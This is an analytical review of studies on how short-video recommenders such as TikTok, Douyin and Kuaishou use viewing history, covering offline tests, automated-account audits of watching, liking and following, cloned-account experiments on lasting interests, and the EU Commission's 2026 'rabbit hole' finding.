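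The results of shuffling tests depend on the set-up and the model. Shuffling reduced SASRec's accuracy by 33% on Klenitskiy and colleagues' games dataset, whereas *Reasoning to Rank* (2026) found that shuffling a video-games dataset left SASRec's average accuracy almost unchanged. *Lost in Sequence* (2025) shuffled the histories used in training and found little effect on recommenders built from large language models. It attributes this to the models' failure to use the order, so the result doesn't mean that the order contains no information.

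A shuffling test would also be harder to interpret on a short-video feed, because the platform chooses the order of the videos, whereas music listeners may choose the order of their songs. A model that predicted better with the original order than with a shuffled one might only have learned how the platform arranges videos.

### What the logs leave out

The same problem affects every offline test to some degree, because the logs cover only videos that the system chose to show. If a feed always followed one boot video with another, a last-video model would predict the next video in its logs very well, even if the viewers would have preferred a concert. A model that recommended the concert would get no credit, because the viewers never saw it. Similarly, a feed that relied on long histories would produce logs that favoured long-history models. Kuaishou and Douyin were already using long histories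 when they ran their tests, so this bias may have exaggerated the benefit of a longer history.

The bias is worst when a model has to pick the next video from a whole catalogue, as in Pandey and colleagues' test. It is milder when the model only has to predict how someone responded to a video they were shown, as in the 2023 Kuaishou test, but even then the engineers can test the model only on videos that the existing system selected.

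Kuaishou has helped produce public datasets that reduce the problem. For *KuaiRand* (2022), the platform inserted randomly chosen videos into people's normal feeds for two weeks without telling them, and recorded 12 kinds of response, including clicks and viewing time. Because the recommender had not picked these videos, people's responses to them test any model more fairly. KuaiRec, another of these datasets, records how a small group of users responded to almost every video in a small collection. Researchers can therefore check nearly any recommendation from that collection, including ones the original system would never have made.

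Tests that use KuaiRand can still have this bias. The random videos are scattered through ordinary feeds, so a model that predicts the next item in someone's history will mostly be predicting the recommender's choices. Pandey and colleagues and Li and colleagues both used this dataset. A better test of memory would vary the length of the history and score predictions only on the random videos.

A/B tests avoid much of this problem because people respond to the videos each model chooses. Together with the offline results, they are strong evidence that Kuaishou and Douyin predict viewing better by using far more than the last video. This evidence is about what people watch, which can differ from what they like.

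Of these tests, the 2026 Douyin experiment comes closest to measuring whether people like their recommendations. Likes rose by 2.4% and dislikes fell by 7.0%. The fall in dislikes is encouraging, because a feed that only kept people watching out of habit would not obviously reduce them. But both figures come only from people who chose to press a button, and the experiment did not ask anyone whether the videos matched their interests.

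## Automated-account audits of which actions change the feed

Engineers at Kuaishou and Douyin can give similar viewers different models and compare the results. Outside researchers can only vary how accounts behave on the same system and compare their feeds. These audits can show whether a feed responds more to watching a video for longer, liking it or following its creator.

### How an audit works

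Boeker and Urman designed a typical audit of TikTok in summer 2021. They created new accounts in pairs, each with its own phone number and internet address. The two accounts in a pair ran at the same time on the same computer, scrolled through the same number of posts on TikTok's website, and looked at each for the same number of seconds. The active account also did something else, such as liking some of the posts, while the other was the control. Most runs covered about 90 posts, and each pair completed about 20 runs, at two a day.

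In some tests, the active account liked posts at random. In others, it liked any post that carried at least one hashtag from a list used to define an interest. The list included hashtags such as "food", "gaming" and "catsoftiktok".

Boeker and Urman used the Jaccard index to measure how far two feeds had diverged. The index is the number of posts that appear in both feeds divided by the number that appear in either. If two accounts each see 90 posts and share 45, they have seen 135 different posts between them, and the index is 45/135, or one-third. Even identical accounts get different feeds, so the test is whether the feeds of an active account and its control diverge faster than those of two accounts that only scroll.

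### The Wall Street Journal's accounts

The Wall Street Journal published the best-known audit of TikTok in July 2021. Its reporters created over 100 automated accounts with fake dates of birth and interests such as yoga, forestry or extreme sports. According to *What Makes TikTok Tick*, TikTok identified most of these interests in less than two hours.

One account, kentucky_96, posed as a 24-year-old from Kentucky. It watched videos with tags such as "depression", "anxiety" and "sad" twice, and all other videos once. 9to5Mac reports that after the first 224 videos, or about 36 minutes of watching, 93% of the videos the account saw were about sadness or depression.

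The Journal's summary, in the archive of IRE, an association of investigative journalists, concludes that TikTok needs only one important piece of information, how long people linger over a video, to work out what they want. The result for the kentucky_96 account shows that watching alone can transform a feed. But rewatching was the account's only signal of interest, so the result can't show whether following a few creators would have changed the feed faster.

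TikTok replied that the accounts did not behave like real users, which is a fair objection to kentucky_96, since few people rewatch every sad video and nothing else. However, 9to5Mac reports that feeds also narrowed dramatically for accounts with several interests. It is hard to tell how typical kentucky_96 was because the Journal did not publish a detailed account of its experiments and results, as Aarne (2022) complains in *Auditing TikTok's Recommender System with Sock Puppets*.

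### Following comes out on top

Boeker and Urman compared the actions directly, completing 39 test scenarios, including the 11 controls, and collecting data on more than 30,000 posts. The table shows how quickly the two feeds in a pair diverged, measured as the average upward slope, across runs, of the percentage of posts that differed between them.

| What the active account did | Runs of about 90 posts | All runs |
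|---|---|---|
| Nothing extra (control pairs) | 0.42% | 0.59% |
| Liked some posts | 0.82% | 0.92% |
| Watched some posts for longer | 0.75% | 0.98% |
| Followed some creators | 2.03% | 1.59% |

Following had the strongest effect by a wide margin, even though the active accounts followed only one randomly chosen creator every other run. Likes and watch time are too close to rank. Likes had the larger effect in the shorter runs, but watch time did across all runs combined. The paper ranks likes second in its abstract and watch time second in its conclusions.

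Following a creator also brought up videos from other creators. In one pair of accounts, the active account did not follow three of the four creators it saw most often. Boeker and Urman suggest that these three were popular and resembled the creators it did follow.

Surprisingly, accounts that watched ten random videos for 25% of their length diverged from their controls faster than accounts that watched ten for 75%. Boeker and Urman offer several explanations, including that TikTok assumes people decide early whether they like a video. Mosnar and colleagues point to a possible design flaw. In some earlier tests, accounts watched the videos of interest for a smaller share of their length than the other videos. If so, the accounts may have signalled the opposite of what the researchers intended.

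### A replication that found almost nothing

In November 2021, a few months later, Aarne ran 14 experiments on TikTok with the Finnish magazine Long Play, nearly all from Finland, and found little or no personalisation. One experiment repeated the kentucky_96 test as closely as possible. In almost six hours, TikTok showed the account only two videos about depression, the first around the 700th video.

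Aarne thinks TikTok probably changed its system in response to the Journal. This fits the timing of TikTok's announcement in December 2021 that it was testing ways to avoid recommending a series of similar videos on subjects such as sadness or extreme dieting. Online Journalism Awards' *Inside TikTok's Dangerously Addictive Algorithm* also says that TikTok disputed the Journal's methods but reported making changes to give people more control.

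The repeat is weaker evidence than it looks, however, because an account can rewatch only what the feed shows it. Aarne's account had only two chances to show an interest in depression. The result is therefore some evidence of how rarely TikTok showed such videos to a new viewer, but very little evidence of how it would have responded to someone who kept rewatching them. Similarly, an account meant to show an interest in frisbee golf got only three relevant videos in total.

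The result from a third account, which simulated an interest in school, is harder to dismiss. The account saw roughly 10,000 videos, watched each of the 3.5% about school twice, and skipped the rest. Although this gave the system about 350 clear signals, the account's feed did not contain clearly more school videos than the feeds of accounts without that interest.

This has other possible explanations. The accounts watched for hours at a time, several shared an internet address, and TikTok had far fewer Finnish videos to choose from than English ones. Aarne also suggests that TikTok may limit how many videos on one topic it shows in a session. AlgorithmWatch's *How researchers are upping their game to audit recommender systems* (2022) adds that, according to internal documents published by Der Spiegel, TikTok's feed withheld some videos it expected users to find interesting. Such a feed could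 look impersonal even if the system had correctly identified a viewer's interests.

### The 2025 reproduction

Mosnar and colleagues repeated the earlier TikTok audits in January and February 2025. They ran 17 scenarios, each with two new accounts, a control and a "personalised" one. In one scenario the two accounts behaved identically, to measure random differences. In the other 16, the personalised account differed from its control in one respect. Every account was meant to complete four sessions of 250 videos, about a day apart, so that TikTok had time to respond between sessions.

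Four of these 16 scenarios changed the account's location. In the remaining 12, the personalised account did one of the following:

- **Watching:** it watched certain videos for between 50% and 400% of their length, choosing either 25 at random per session or all those with hashtags on a list of interests.
- **Liking:** it liked ten random videos per session, every video with a listed hashtag, or every video by one of 30 popular creators.
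- **Following:** it followed five or ten random creators per session.

This time, watching had the strongest effect on the feed, followed by following. Liking had an effect only when the account chose videos by interest. Watching less than the whole video made little difference. Watching it twice had hardly more effect than watching it once, but watching it four times had a strong effect.

Mosnar and colleagues based this ranking on how often videos in the two accounts' feeds had a matching hashtag. Between the first 125 videos and the last 125, the match between the personalised account and its control fell by 2.06 percentage points when the account watched randomly chosen videos for longer, and by 1.35 points when it chose those videos by interest. These changes are small compared with the variation among American control accounts, whose match ranged from about 80% to 90%. Most scenarios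 also used only one pair of accounts. Mosnar and colleagues repeated a few scenarios and found no significant differences, which supports the claim that watching now matters more than following, but the evidence is still rather thin.

### A different measure gives a different answer

The ranking also depends on the measure. Researchers often expect a feed to move from general hits to less popular, niche videos as it adapts to a viewer, so Mosnar and colleagues compared the average view counts of the first 125 and last 125 videos.

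| What the personalised account did | Change in views, control | Change in views, personalised |
|---|---|---|
| Liked or followed at random | −18% | −67% |
| Liked by interest or creator | −66% | −64% |
| Watched random videos for longer | −38% | −2% |
| Watched by interest for longer | −64% | −70% |

By this measure, random likes and follows had by far the largest effect, and watching random videos for longer seemed to make a feed less personal. But neither result seems reliable, because the controls in the first two rows followed the same rule, watching every video and doing nothing else, yet views fell by 18% in one group and 66% in the other. This suggests that chance alone can produce a gap of 48 percentage points.

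A third measure was the percentage of videos with a hashtag on the interest list. This rose steadily for accounts that watched such videos for longer. For accounts that liked them, it fell at first, then climbed above the level for the watching accounts after about 1,000 videos. Mosnar and colleagues interpret this as TikTok exploring other topics before exploiting the likes. But the four sessions of 250 videos ended at about that point, so a longer experiment is needed to confirm the late rise.

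Overall, about 36% of videos matched the list of tags, whether the accounts liked them or watched them for longer. Videos could match without any personalisation, because the list included tags as broad as "food", "fun" and "love", and the count also accepted longer tags that contained them. Without the percentage for a control account, it is impossible to say how much of the 36% was due to personalisation.

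Differences in measurement also complicate the comparison with 2021. Mosnar and colleagues found an average hashtag similarity of only 10% between the feeds of two accounts that behaved identically, compared this with 35% in Boeker and Urman's study, and concluded that TikTok's recommendations had become much more diverse. But the 35% is the overlap in posts. Boeker and Urman's figure for hashtags, calculated across whole feeds, was about 41%.

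Mosnar and colleagues instead compared every video in one feed with every video in the other, then averaged the results. This method gives low scores even to identical feeds. Suppose two accounts see the same 250 videos, no two of which share a hashtag. Each video matches only its copy in the other feed, so the average similarity is 1/250, or 0.4%. In the audit, videos within a single account's feed had an average similarity of only about 20%. The fall from 35% to 10% therefore does not show that TikTok's feeds have become more varied since 2021, though they may well have.

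### Likes and follows that TikTok may not have counted

After the audit, Mosnar and colleagues used European data protection law to request the accounts' records from TikTok. The records of what the accounts had watched were almost exactly right, but for most accounts the likes and follows were missing. They were also missing for ordinary accounts that people used only through the website, whereas those made in the mobile app appeared as expected.

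If the likes and follows missing from the exported records never reached TikTok's recommender, the audit compared watching with doing nothing, and watch time would have ranked higher even if liking and following do change the feed. An action could be missing from the records but still reach the recommender, so this isn't certain, but it makes the weak effect of liking and following much less informative.

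Boeker and Urman also used the website, but the missing records can't account for their result. Their accounts' feeds changed after the accounts followed creators, so TikTok must have been using at least some of those follows in 2021. The safest conclusion from the two studies is that following had a strong effect in 2021 and that its effect in 2025 is unknown.

The same problem could produce misleading results in an audit that does not fix an account's actions in advance. *AutoLike* (2025) describes a method that tries to maximize its total reward over time, with high rewards for videos on a chosen topic. If a platform ignored the account's likes, such a method would learn that liking is useless.

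### Why audits are hard to repeat

An audit can't be repeated exactly, because a recommender responds to what other people have done as well as to the account itself, and both the videos and the software keep changing. Mosnar and colleagues also had some avoidable difficulties. The code for one earlier study was incomplete, and the link to the code for another did not work. Repeating the audits took them about nine person-months, and they had to keep rewriting their program because TikTok kept changing its website. About one item in four was now an advertisement, and one in 20 was a livestream.

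TikTok also tries to remove automated accounts. It banned five during the audit and another 15 afterwards, mostly ones that only watched. In Italy it banned accounts so quickly that the researchers had to give up. TikTok may show a suspected account a different feed before banning it, so its efforts to remove these accounts could have affected the results as well as reduced the amount of data.

*Algorithmic Audits on TikTok*, a summary by KInIT, the Slovak institute where Mosnar and colleagues work, recommends running the same audit continuously on several platforms. This would make it easier to tell a change in the recommender from a difference in method. For now, rankings of which actions most affect the feed can remain in circulation after the recommender has changed. In March 2026, *Auditing Algorithmic Personalization in TikTok Comment Sections* still cited Boeker and Urman's finding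 that following is the strongest driver of personalisation.

Some researchers have replaced fixed rules with language models because of the same concern about realism that TikTok raised in 2021. Morosini, Cen and colleagues (2026), in *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale*, argue that rule-following accounts are "flat" and too predictable. On the social network X, they ran 1,120 accounts whose language models read each post and decided, in character, whether to like it, follow its author, read the replies or ignore it. These accounts behave more like people, and they work well for testing how a platform responds to a user's stated age or location. They are less suited to comparing actions, because an agent that likes a post may also follow its author, whereas a simple rule can change one action and keep the others the same.

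### YouTube Shorts and Reels

The audits that compare watching, liking and following all cover TikTok, mostly its website. *The DSA's Blind Spot* (2026), an audit of TikTok's advertising in December 2025, also ran its accounts in a desktop browser. No comparable audit of Instagram or Facebook Reels appears to have been published. Following may matter more on Reels, because it draws some of its candidate videos from accounts a person follows, but nobody outside Meta has tested this.

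*Simulating User Watch-Time to Investigate Bias in YouTube Shorts Recommendations* tested the effect of watch time alone. It started from 4,000 videos on four topics and followed YouTube's recommendations for 50 steps from each. In one condition, a program watched every video for three seconds. In the other, a language model judged each video's relevance to the topic from its title, and the program watched for 3, 15 or 60 seconds accordingly.

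The same model scored every recommended video as 0 (irrelevant), 1 (somewhat relevant) or 2 (highly relevant). The table shows the cumulative score over 50 steps, out of a maximum of about 100.

| Topic | Three seconds each | Longer if relevant | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russia in general | 8.10 | 15.92 | 97% |
| China in general | 5.14 | 12.88 | 151% |
| Russia–Ukraine war | 6.82 | 8.45 | 24% |
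| South China Sea dispute | 5.06 | 5.75 | 14% |

Watching relevant videos for longer clearly changed the recommendations, but much more for broad topics than for narrow ones. The researchers conclude that YouTube responds less to an interest in detailed or complex subjects. The difference may also arise because more videos count as relevant to a broad topic. For example, more videos are relevant to China than to a dispute over part of the nearby sea, so a system that recommended roughly similar videos would find more relevant ones for China even if it treated both interests alike.

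Even the best score, 15.92 over 50 videos, averages only 0.32 out of 2 per video, so most recommendations had little or nothing to do with the topic. This may be partly because the sessions were logged out and started with no cookies, which left YouTube with at most 50 videos to learn from. The test cannot measure what Shorts recommends to someone with years of viewing history.

*PersonaAct* found that feeds on the Chinese platforms Bilibili, Douyin and Kuaishou became less diverse as its simulated viewers kept watching, and that the platforms differed in how much their feeds adjusted when the viewers' behaviour changed. It tested only two personas, and their actions varied together, so it does not show which action caused the narrowing.

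### Watch time in both kinds of model

A feed can respond quickly to watch time whether the system learns a viewer's tastes or only matches videos to ones already watched, so a quick response doesn't prove that it is learning tastes. A longer view can raise a video's weight in a profile or in a sum of similarities. Even a system that matches only the last video watched needs some cutoff to decide which videos count as watched, so watch time can affect its feed too.

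A last-video model could also produce the extreme case of kentucky_96, whose feed could stay at 93% depression videos as long as nearly every one of them led to another. A finding that following matters more than watching shows how much weight the system gives each action, but not how long either action keeps affecting the feed.

Comparing random with consistent choices is more useful. If a system adds up signals over many videos, likes or long views on one theme should reinforce each other, while random ones should largely cancel out. If it responds only to the last video, random choices should change the feed about as much as consistent ones. In Boeker and Urman's watch-time tests, feeds diverged faster when accounts chose videos by interest (a slope of 0.95%) than when they chose at random (0.67%). This favours a system that adds up signals, but the accounts with interests may have watched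 more videos for longer, since their rule set no limit on the number. Mosnar and colleagues found small differences in which random choices had the larger effect.

Another possible test is to have an account establish an interest and then skip every video. If the topic's share of the feed did not fall, the system could be using a profile of the viewer's tastes, but it could also be matching videos to the last one watched and ignoring skips, since the last video watched would not have changed. Separating these explanations requires accounts that keep watching new material and a record of the order of the videos. Baumann and colleagues collected such data on TikTok.

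## Automated-account audits of whether interests last

Between June and August 2024, Baumann and colleagues ran 42 automated accounts on TikTok's website. Fourteen were assigned an interest in gaming, fourteen in food and fourteen in both. Each account watched about 3,000 videos over roughly a week. A language model used each video's description and hashtags to classify whether it matched the account's interest. The account liked and replayed matching videos and followed their creators, but watched only 5–10% of each of the others.

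| Interest | Matching videos began to increase after | Matching share over the whole run |
|---|---|---|
| Gaming | 66 videos | 67.4% |
| Food | 140 videos | 52.3% |
| Both | 93 videos | 67.2% |

The starting points are averages. In the journal version, published in February 2026, Baumann and colleagues still report that rapid growth starts within the first 200 videos in most cases.

These shares are far above what TikTok showed accounts without the interest. Food accounts got about 3% gaming videos, and gaming accounts got just under 2% food videos. But individual accounts varied widely, from 53% to 92% gaming videos among gaming accounts and from 37% to 86% food videos among food accounts. These figures are higher than the averages in the table, perhaps because they leave out videos without a description or hashtags. Accounts that started in early June had the lowest shares, and those that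 started in late July had some of the highest. All the accounts followed the same rules, so something about TikTok or its supply of videos probably changed over the summer.

The accounts were inactive every night from 2 a.m. to 9 a.m. If TikTok had kept no record of an account's interest overnight, it would have had to relearn that interest each morning. At the average speed for gaming accounts, relearning would have taken 66 of the day's roughly 500 videos and kept the share of matching videos below about 87%. Four gaming accounts had shares between 89% and 92%. Unless TikTok relearned those accounts' interest much faster than average, it kept some record of the interest from one day to the next.

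### Which topic follows which

Baumann and colleagues also compared the topic of each video with the topic of the next one. For gaming accounts, the next video was about gaming 68.4% of the time after a gaming video and 67% of the time after an off-topic video. For food accounts, the figures for food videos were 56% after a food video and 49.7% after an off-topic video.

The gaming figures seem to show that the last video played makes almost no difference. They rule out a system that matches whatever has just played, because off-topic videos would then lead to more off-topic videos, but they don't rule out one that matches the last video the viewer engaged with. A gaming account moved on quickly from everything except gaming videos, so the last video it had engaged with was always about gaming. After three off-topic clips in a row, such a system would still be matching the earlier gaming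 video, and the two percentages would be nearly equal, as they are here.

The accounts with two interests are more informative, because the last video they engaged with could be about either topic.

| Video just shown | Next is gaming | Next is food | Next is off-topic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaming | 54.1% | 14.7% | 31.2% |
| Food | 39.5% | 26.0% | 34.5% |
| Off-topic | 46.2% | 18.0% | 35.8% |

Gaming videos outnumbered food videos by about 3.7 to 1 after a gaming video and by 1.5 to 1 after a food video. Probably both interests persisted, and the latest video shifted recommendations towards its own topic.

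The evidence that earlier viewing mattered is strong. Accounts interested in both food and gaming got 39.5% gaming videos immediately after a food video, while food accounts got about 3% overall. The earlier interest in gaming therefore made a difference of roughly 36 percentage points, whereas it would have made none if only the last video counted. Among the accounts with both interests, having just seen a gaming video instead of a food video made a difference of less than 15 points.

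This comparison does not show how much viewing history the system used. In a feed that is half gaming, almost any ten videos in a row will include some gaming, so a system that used only the last ten could produce the same table. Two accounts that started in late June are better evidence that the system used a longer history. Their feeds were 65–67% gaming and 11–12% food, several times the food share of accounts interested only in gaming. With about one food video in nine, a system that used only the last few videos would often have had no food video to match.

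Another explanation is that the accounts followed the creator of every matching video. Those follows could keep both topics in the feed even if TikTok inferred nothing about the accounts' interests from what they watched. The list of follows would still be a lasting record, but one the viewer had made explicitly.

In three of the fourteen accounts, one of the two interests did not persist, making up about 2% of the feed or less. One account saw only ten gaming videos among 1,774, although it was programmed to like and replay any that appeared. Two accounts that started on the same day with the same instructions ended up with very different feeds, one with 60% food and 26% gaming and the other with 2% food and 91% gaming. Early luck may explain this. An account that happens to see several gaming videos first engages with them, gets more, and has fewer chances to show its interest in food.

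### Does the last video really tilt the mix?

The tilt towards the latest topic is harder to interpret, partly because TikTok sends videos in batches. If its website still loaded about 30 at a time, as Boeker and Urman found in 2021, the server could have reacted to the last video watched only when choosing the first video of each batch, or about one video in 30. Even if the last video completely determined the topic of that first video, the overall percentages would shift by only about 3 points. With batches of ten, they would shift by at most 10 points.

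The measured shifts are larger. A gaming video was 14.6 percentage points more likely after a gaming video than after a food video, and a food video was 11.3 points more likely after a food video than after a gaming video. Unless the website loaded much smaller batches, an immediate reaction to the last video cannot explain these shifts. Recent viewing could still cause them less directly. If an account watched several food videos in one batch, the server might include more food in the next, and neighbouring videos in that batch would then be more likely to share a topic.

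Serving videos in batches does not make a pure last-video model more plausible. If the server chose a whole batch to match one food video, food would follow food most of the time, but food followed food in 26% of measured cases.

Slow drift is a more serious alternative. A feed in which the last video has no influence could be 65% gaming and 6% food for the first half of the week, and 33% gaming and 30% food for the second. A food video would probably come from the second half, and so would the video after it. Across the whole week, gaming would make up 54% of the videos that follow a gaming video and 38% of those that follow a food video, while food would make up 14% and 26%. All four figures are within about a percentage point of the measured ones, and the figures after an off-topic video would be within two points.

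This invented feed shows only that a gradual change in the mix could produce the entire tilt. Baumann and colleagues found phases in some feeds when they fitted their more complex model, most of all in the food accounts. But that model recorded only whether each video matched an interest, so it couldn't detect a shift from mostly gaming to mostly food. Phases might also explain why food accounts got more food videos after a food video than after an off-topic one. A food share that alternated between 41% and 66% would produce a gap of that size.

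Differences between accounts could also create a false tilt. If the researchers had pooled all fourteen feeds, most of the food videos, and so most of the videos that followed them, would have come from a few accounts with a lot of food. With the accounts' actual shares, food would then follow food about 47% of the time even if the last video had no influence. The published figure is much lower, and the paper describes its single-interest figures as averages, so the researchers probably made a table for each account and averaged the tables. That avoids the problem, but the account with ten gaming videos then counts as much in the average for what follows gaming as each account with more than 2,000.

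The recorded feeds could help settle the question if a researcher compared each video with the one 20 or 50 places later, rather than with the next one. A tilt caused by phases lasting days would be about as strong at that distance as between adjacent videos, while a tilt caused by the last few videos would have mostly disappeared. Until someone does this, the table is good evidence that the feed can serve two interests side by side, but weak evidence that it reacts to the latest video.

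### Cloned accounts that lose interest

Baumann and colleagues' accounts never stopped engaging with their topics, so the high shares may have lasted only because the accounts kept reinforcing them. Kaplan and colleagues used cloned accounts on TikTok's mobile app to test what happens when an account changes its behaviour.

To check that cloning worked, the researchers had one account watch cooking videos and copied its history to four new accounts. They then requested the next 200 videos for each of these five accounts and for three accounts with no history. The clones got similar shares of cooking videos to one another and to the original, with no statistically significant differences, and considerably more than the accounts with no history. TikTok can therefore personalise a feed from a viewing record alone, even for an account that has never played a video. The check doesn't show how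 much of the record TikTok used, because the clones also inherited the original's last video, and a system that matched only that video would have produced the same result.

In the main experiments, a new account searched for a topic and watched 25 of the results. It then went through 200 videos in its feed, finishing those on the topic and skipping the rest. Another account skipped every video.

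| Topic | Account that watched the topic | Account that skipped everything |
|---|---|---|
| Cooking | 44.5% | 8.5% |
| Sports betting | 44.5% | 1.5% |
| Fitness | 38% | 1.5% |

The researchers then cloned a cooking account six times. Two clones kept watching cooking videos, two skipped everything, and two marked every cooking video "Not Interested". Over the next 200 videos per account, cooking made up 30.5% of the feed for the clones that kept watching, 16% for those that skipped, and 4.75% for those that marked cooking videos "Not Interested". The 30.5% is lower than the 44.5% in the table, perhaps because the clones did not inherit the 25 videos the original account had watched from search results.

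The skipping accounts are the most relevant to how the system retains interests. The last video they had finished was always about cooking, so a system that matched it and ignored skips would have shown them as much cooking as the clones that kept watching. They got about half as much, so either skips reduce recommendations on a topic or the effect of old viewing fades as new videos go by. Their share, 16%, was still nearly twice the 8.5% in the earlier baseline feed. That fits a record of interest that weakens gradually, although the 16% is an average over 200 videos, including the early ones, when the interest was still recent.

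The clones that used the "Not Interested" button watched each cooking video before marking it, so their watch time signalled interest while the button signalled the opposite. The button clearly outweighed the watch time, as the share of cooking videos in their feeds was not significantly different from that of an account with no interest in cooking. Kaplan and colleagues repeated the comparison of skipping and "Not Interested" five times for each topic. The button reduced the topic significantly more than skipping did in three of the five runs for cooking, three for fitness and four for sports betting. In the other runs, skipping worked about as well.

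### Why a relapse is ambiguous

After showing disinterest in the topic for 200 videos, some of the accounts started watching it again, while matching accounts continued to skip it or mark it "Not Interested". Kaplan and colleagues called it a relapse if the account that had resumed watching got significantly more videos on the topic than its match over the next 200 videos.

| Topic | Relapses after skipping | Relapses after "Not Interested" |
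|---|---|---|
| Cooking | 5 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Fitness | 4 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Sports betting | 2 of 5 | 1 of 5 |

TikTok may have kept a record of the old interest, but a system with no record of it could also produce a relapse. The accounts were watching the topic again, and TikTok can learn an interest from scratch in fewer than 200 videos. Baumann and colleagues' new gaming accounts needed only 66 on average before gaming videos became more common, although those accounts also liked videos and followed creators.

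The comparison group cannot show whether the system retained the earlier interest, because its accounts were still showing disinterest. A relapse therefore shows that watching a topic brings more of it than rejecting it does, which would be true either way. To detect memory, the researchers would have needed to compare the returning accounts with accounts watching the topic for the first time.

Cloned accounts could test whether TikTok remembers an interest after a viewer drops it. One clone would inherit a full history of watching cooking videos and then skipping them, and another would inherit only the skipping. Both would then finish every cooking video they saw. If cooking videos returned faster to the first clone's feed, TikTok must have kept some trace of the original interest. If they increased equally fast in both feeds, their return would be ordinary learning from the new viewing.

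It would also help to count how many relevant videos each account was shown, since an account can't watch cooking videos that never appear in its feed. In 200 videos, a 16% share is about 32 cooking videos, while a 4.75% share is fewer than ten. There may have been fewer relapses after "Not Interested" because the button has a lasting effect, or only because the accounts had few relevant videos to watch when they returned to the topic. This scarcity could also explain why relapses were least common for sports betting, which was rare in the baseline feed.

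A clearer sign of memory would be a topic that returned before the account had watched any more videos about it. A researcher could test for this with Kaplan and colleagues' method, which requests upcoming videos without reporting any viewing. The researcher would stop using an account after the skipping phase, then request its next 200 videos a day, a week and a month later. If the share of cooking videos rose while the account was idle, the system would have retained the interest despite the skipping.

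### Interests that fade while the account keeps watching

A feed can also drop a topic even though the account keeps engaging with it. For *Algorithmic Audit of Personalisation Drift in Polarising Topics on TikTok*, Pecher, Tuna and colleagues (2026) ran 68 accounts with American internet addresses on TikTok's website in September 2025 and January 2026. The topics were the flat-earth conspiracy theory, vaccination, climate change and US politics, with cooking as a neutral comparison. Each account on a polarising topic supported one side, except for a few that took both. The one-sided accounts watched, liked and bookmarked every matching video and skipped videos from the other side.

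Half of the main accounts first searched for cooking videos and watched 25, then did the same for their polarising topic. They waited a day, then spent about an hour a day on the For You feed for 15 days. Videos on the two topics soon made up around 70% of the feed, but nearly all were about cooking. After three days, the accounts searched for the polarising topic again and watched 25 more videos, but this had hardly any effect.

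This is some evidence that the system doesn't rely on the latest viewing, since the polarising videos were the most recent ones both times. It isn't conclusive, because TikTok may give less weight to videos that people find through search. Also, once a few cooking videos appeared in the feed, the accounts watched those too, so cooking was again the latest thing they had watched.

The other half searched only for their polarising topic, but watched any cooking videos that turned up in the feed. The table shows the results for the eight accounts with each topic.

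| Topic | Videos on the topic, eight accounts together | What happened over 15 days |
|---|---|---|
| Climate change | 6 | Cooking took over |
| Vaccination | 126 | A few early on, then cooking took over |
| Flat earth | 735 | Increased at first, then cooking took over after about five days |
| US politics | 5,117 | Stayed at a high level alongside cooking |

The politics accounts support the finding that TikTok can serve two interests at once. Politics soon reached about 60–80% of their feeds, while cooking settled at around a quarter, and the balance between the two stayed roughly stable. Near the end of the third and sixth days, the matching videos fell to about 20% of the feed before recovering. Pecher and colleagues interpret these dips as exploration. The recovery suggests that TikTok had retained information about the accounts' interests, although the accounts also gave it new evidence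 by watching the matching videos that remained.

The results for the flat-earth accounts are harder to explain. Their feeds clearly shifted toward flat-earth videos, then away from them, even though the accounts were still liking and bookmarking every one that matched their side. If the system only followed the viewer's behaviour, the topic should have lasted as long as the engagement did. TikTok may limit topics associated with misinformation, or it may have run short of suitable flat-earth videos, whereas cooking videos are plentiful.

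Pecher and colleagues argue that popularity cannot be the whole explanation, because the leading hashtags for vaccination and US politics had similar numbers of uses, around 20 to 30 million. That makes a shortage of vaccination videos a less likely explanation. But a hashtag count includes videos on both sides of an issue and any that TikTok will not recommend, so it does not show how many suitable videos were available to each account.

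In either case, if a topic disappears from the feed, that is poor evidence that the system has lost its record of the interest. TikTok might have an accurate record of what an account watches and still not show it those videos.

A smaller test used four accounts that watched political videos from both left and right. The researchers scored the mix from −1 (all left-leaning) to 1 (all right-leaning). The score started at about −0.7 and drifted to about −0.8 over nine days. As with gaming and food, the accounts responded the same way to both kinds of video but did not receive equal amounts of each. The researchers caution that the drift may reflect which videos were popular at the time, and four accounts are too few to show a general preference for one side.

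### The European Commission's "rabbit hole" findings

The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach*, dated 6 November 2026, announces a preliminary finding that TikTok has broken the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. The Commission says that the more a user interacts with one type of content, the more of it the feed recommends. It calls the result a "rabbit hole" and says the repetition can harm people's mental health when the videos are about subjects such as sadness, isolation or body image.

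Isola (2026) explains in *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* that Article 34 of the Act requires large platforms to assess the risks their systems create, and Article 35 requires them to take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against those risks. The Commission has preliminarily found that TikTok did neither adequately.

A preliminary finding is a formal accusation, and TikTok can examine the Commission's evidence and challenge it before any final decision. According to AsiaOne's *EU charges TikTok over harmful algorithmic 'rabbit hole' effects* (2026), the company could eventually be fined up to 6% of its owner's global annual turnover. TikTok called the Commission's statements "fundamentally inaccurate", said they "distort our platform's architecture", and said it gives users direct control over what they see.

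The Commission's evidence is difficult to assess from outside. Martin (2026), in *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’*, reports that officials obtained internal company documents and examined about 20,000 videos, with help from mental-health specialists and system-design experts. They kept their testing methods secret so that platforms could not adapt to them. One official said the team had not needed access to the exact algorithm.

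That makes sense for a case about risk, because a long run of videos about sadness could be harmful whatever kind of model produced it. But it also means the findings reveal little about which kind of model the system uses. If recommendations really increase with the amount of interaction, the system must be using more than the last video, but it could be building a profile of the viewer or adding up similarities to many past videos.

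The Commission's criticism of TikTok's controls bears more directly on memory. As Martin reports it, the criticism is that refreshing the feed helps only briefly and that tapping "Not interested" stops working after a while. If the old topics return before the person watches any more videos about them, TikTok must have kept a record of the interest. But if the person watches a few of the first videos on those topics to appear, the feed could be relearning the interest, as it could have been in the relapse experiments.

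This does not necessarily contradict Kaplan and colleagues' cooking test, in which "Not Interested" brought the topic down to its normal level. Their accounts marked every cooking video they recognised for 200 videos in a row, which few people would do, and the test ended too soon to show whether the button would have kept working for weeks. The Commission and the researchers may both be right if the button works well while someone keeps pressing it and less well afterwards.

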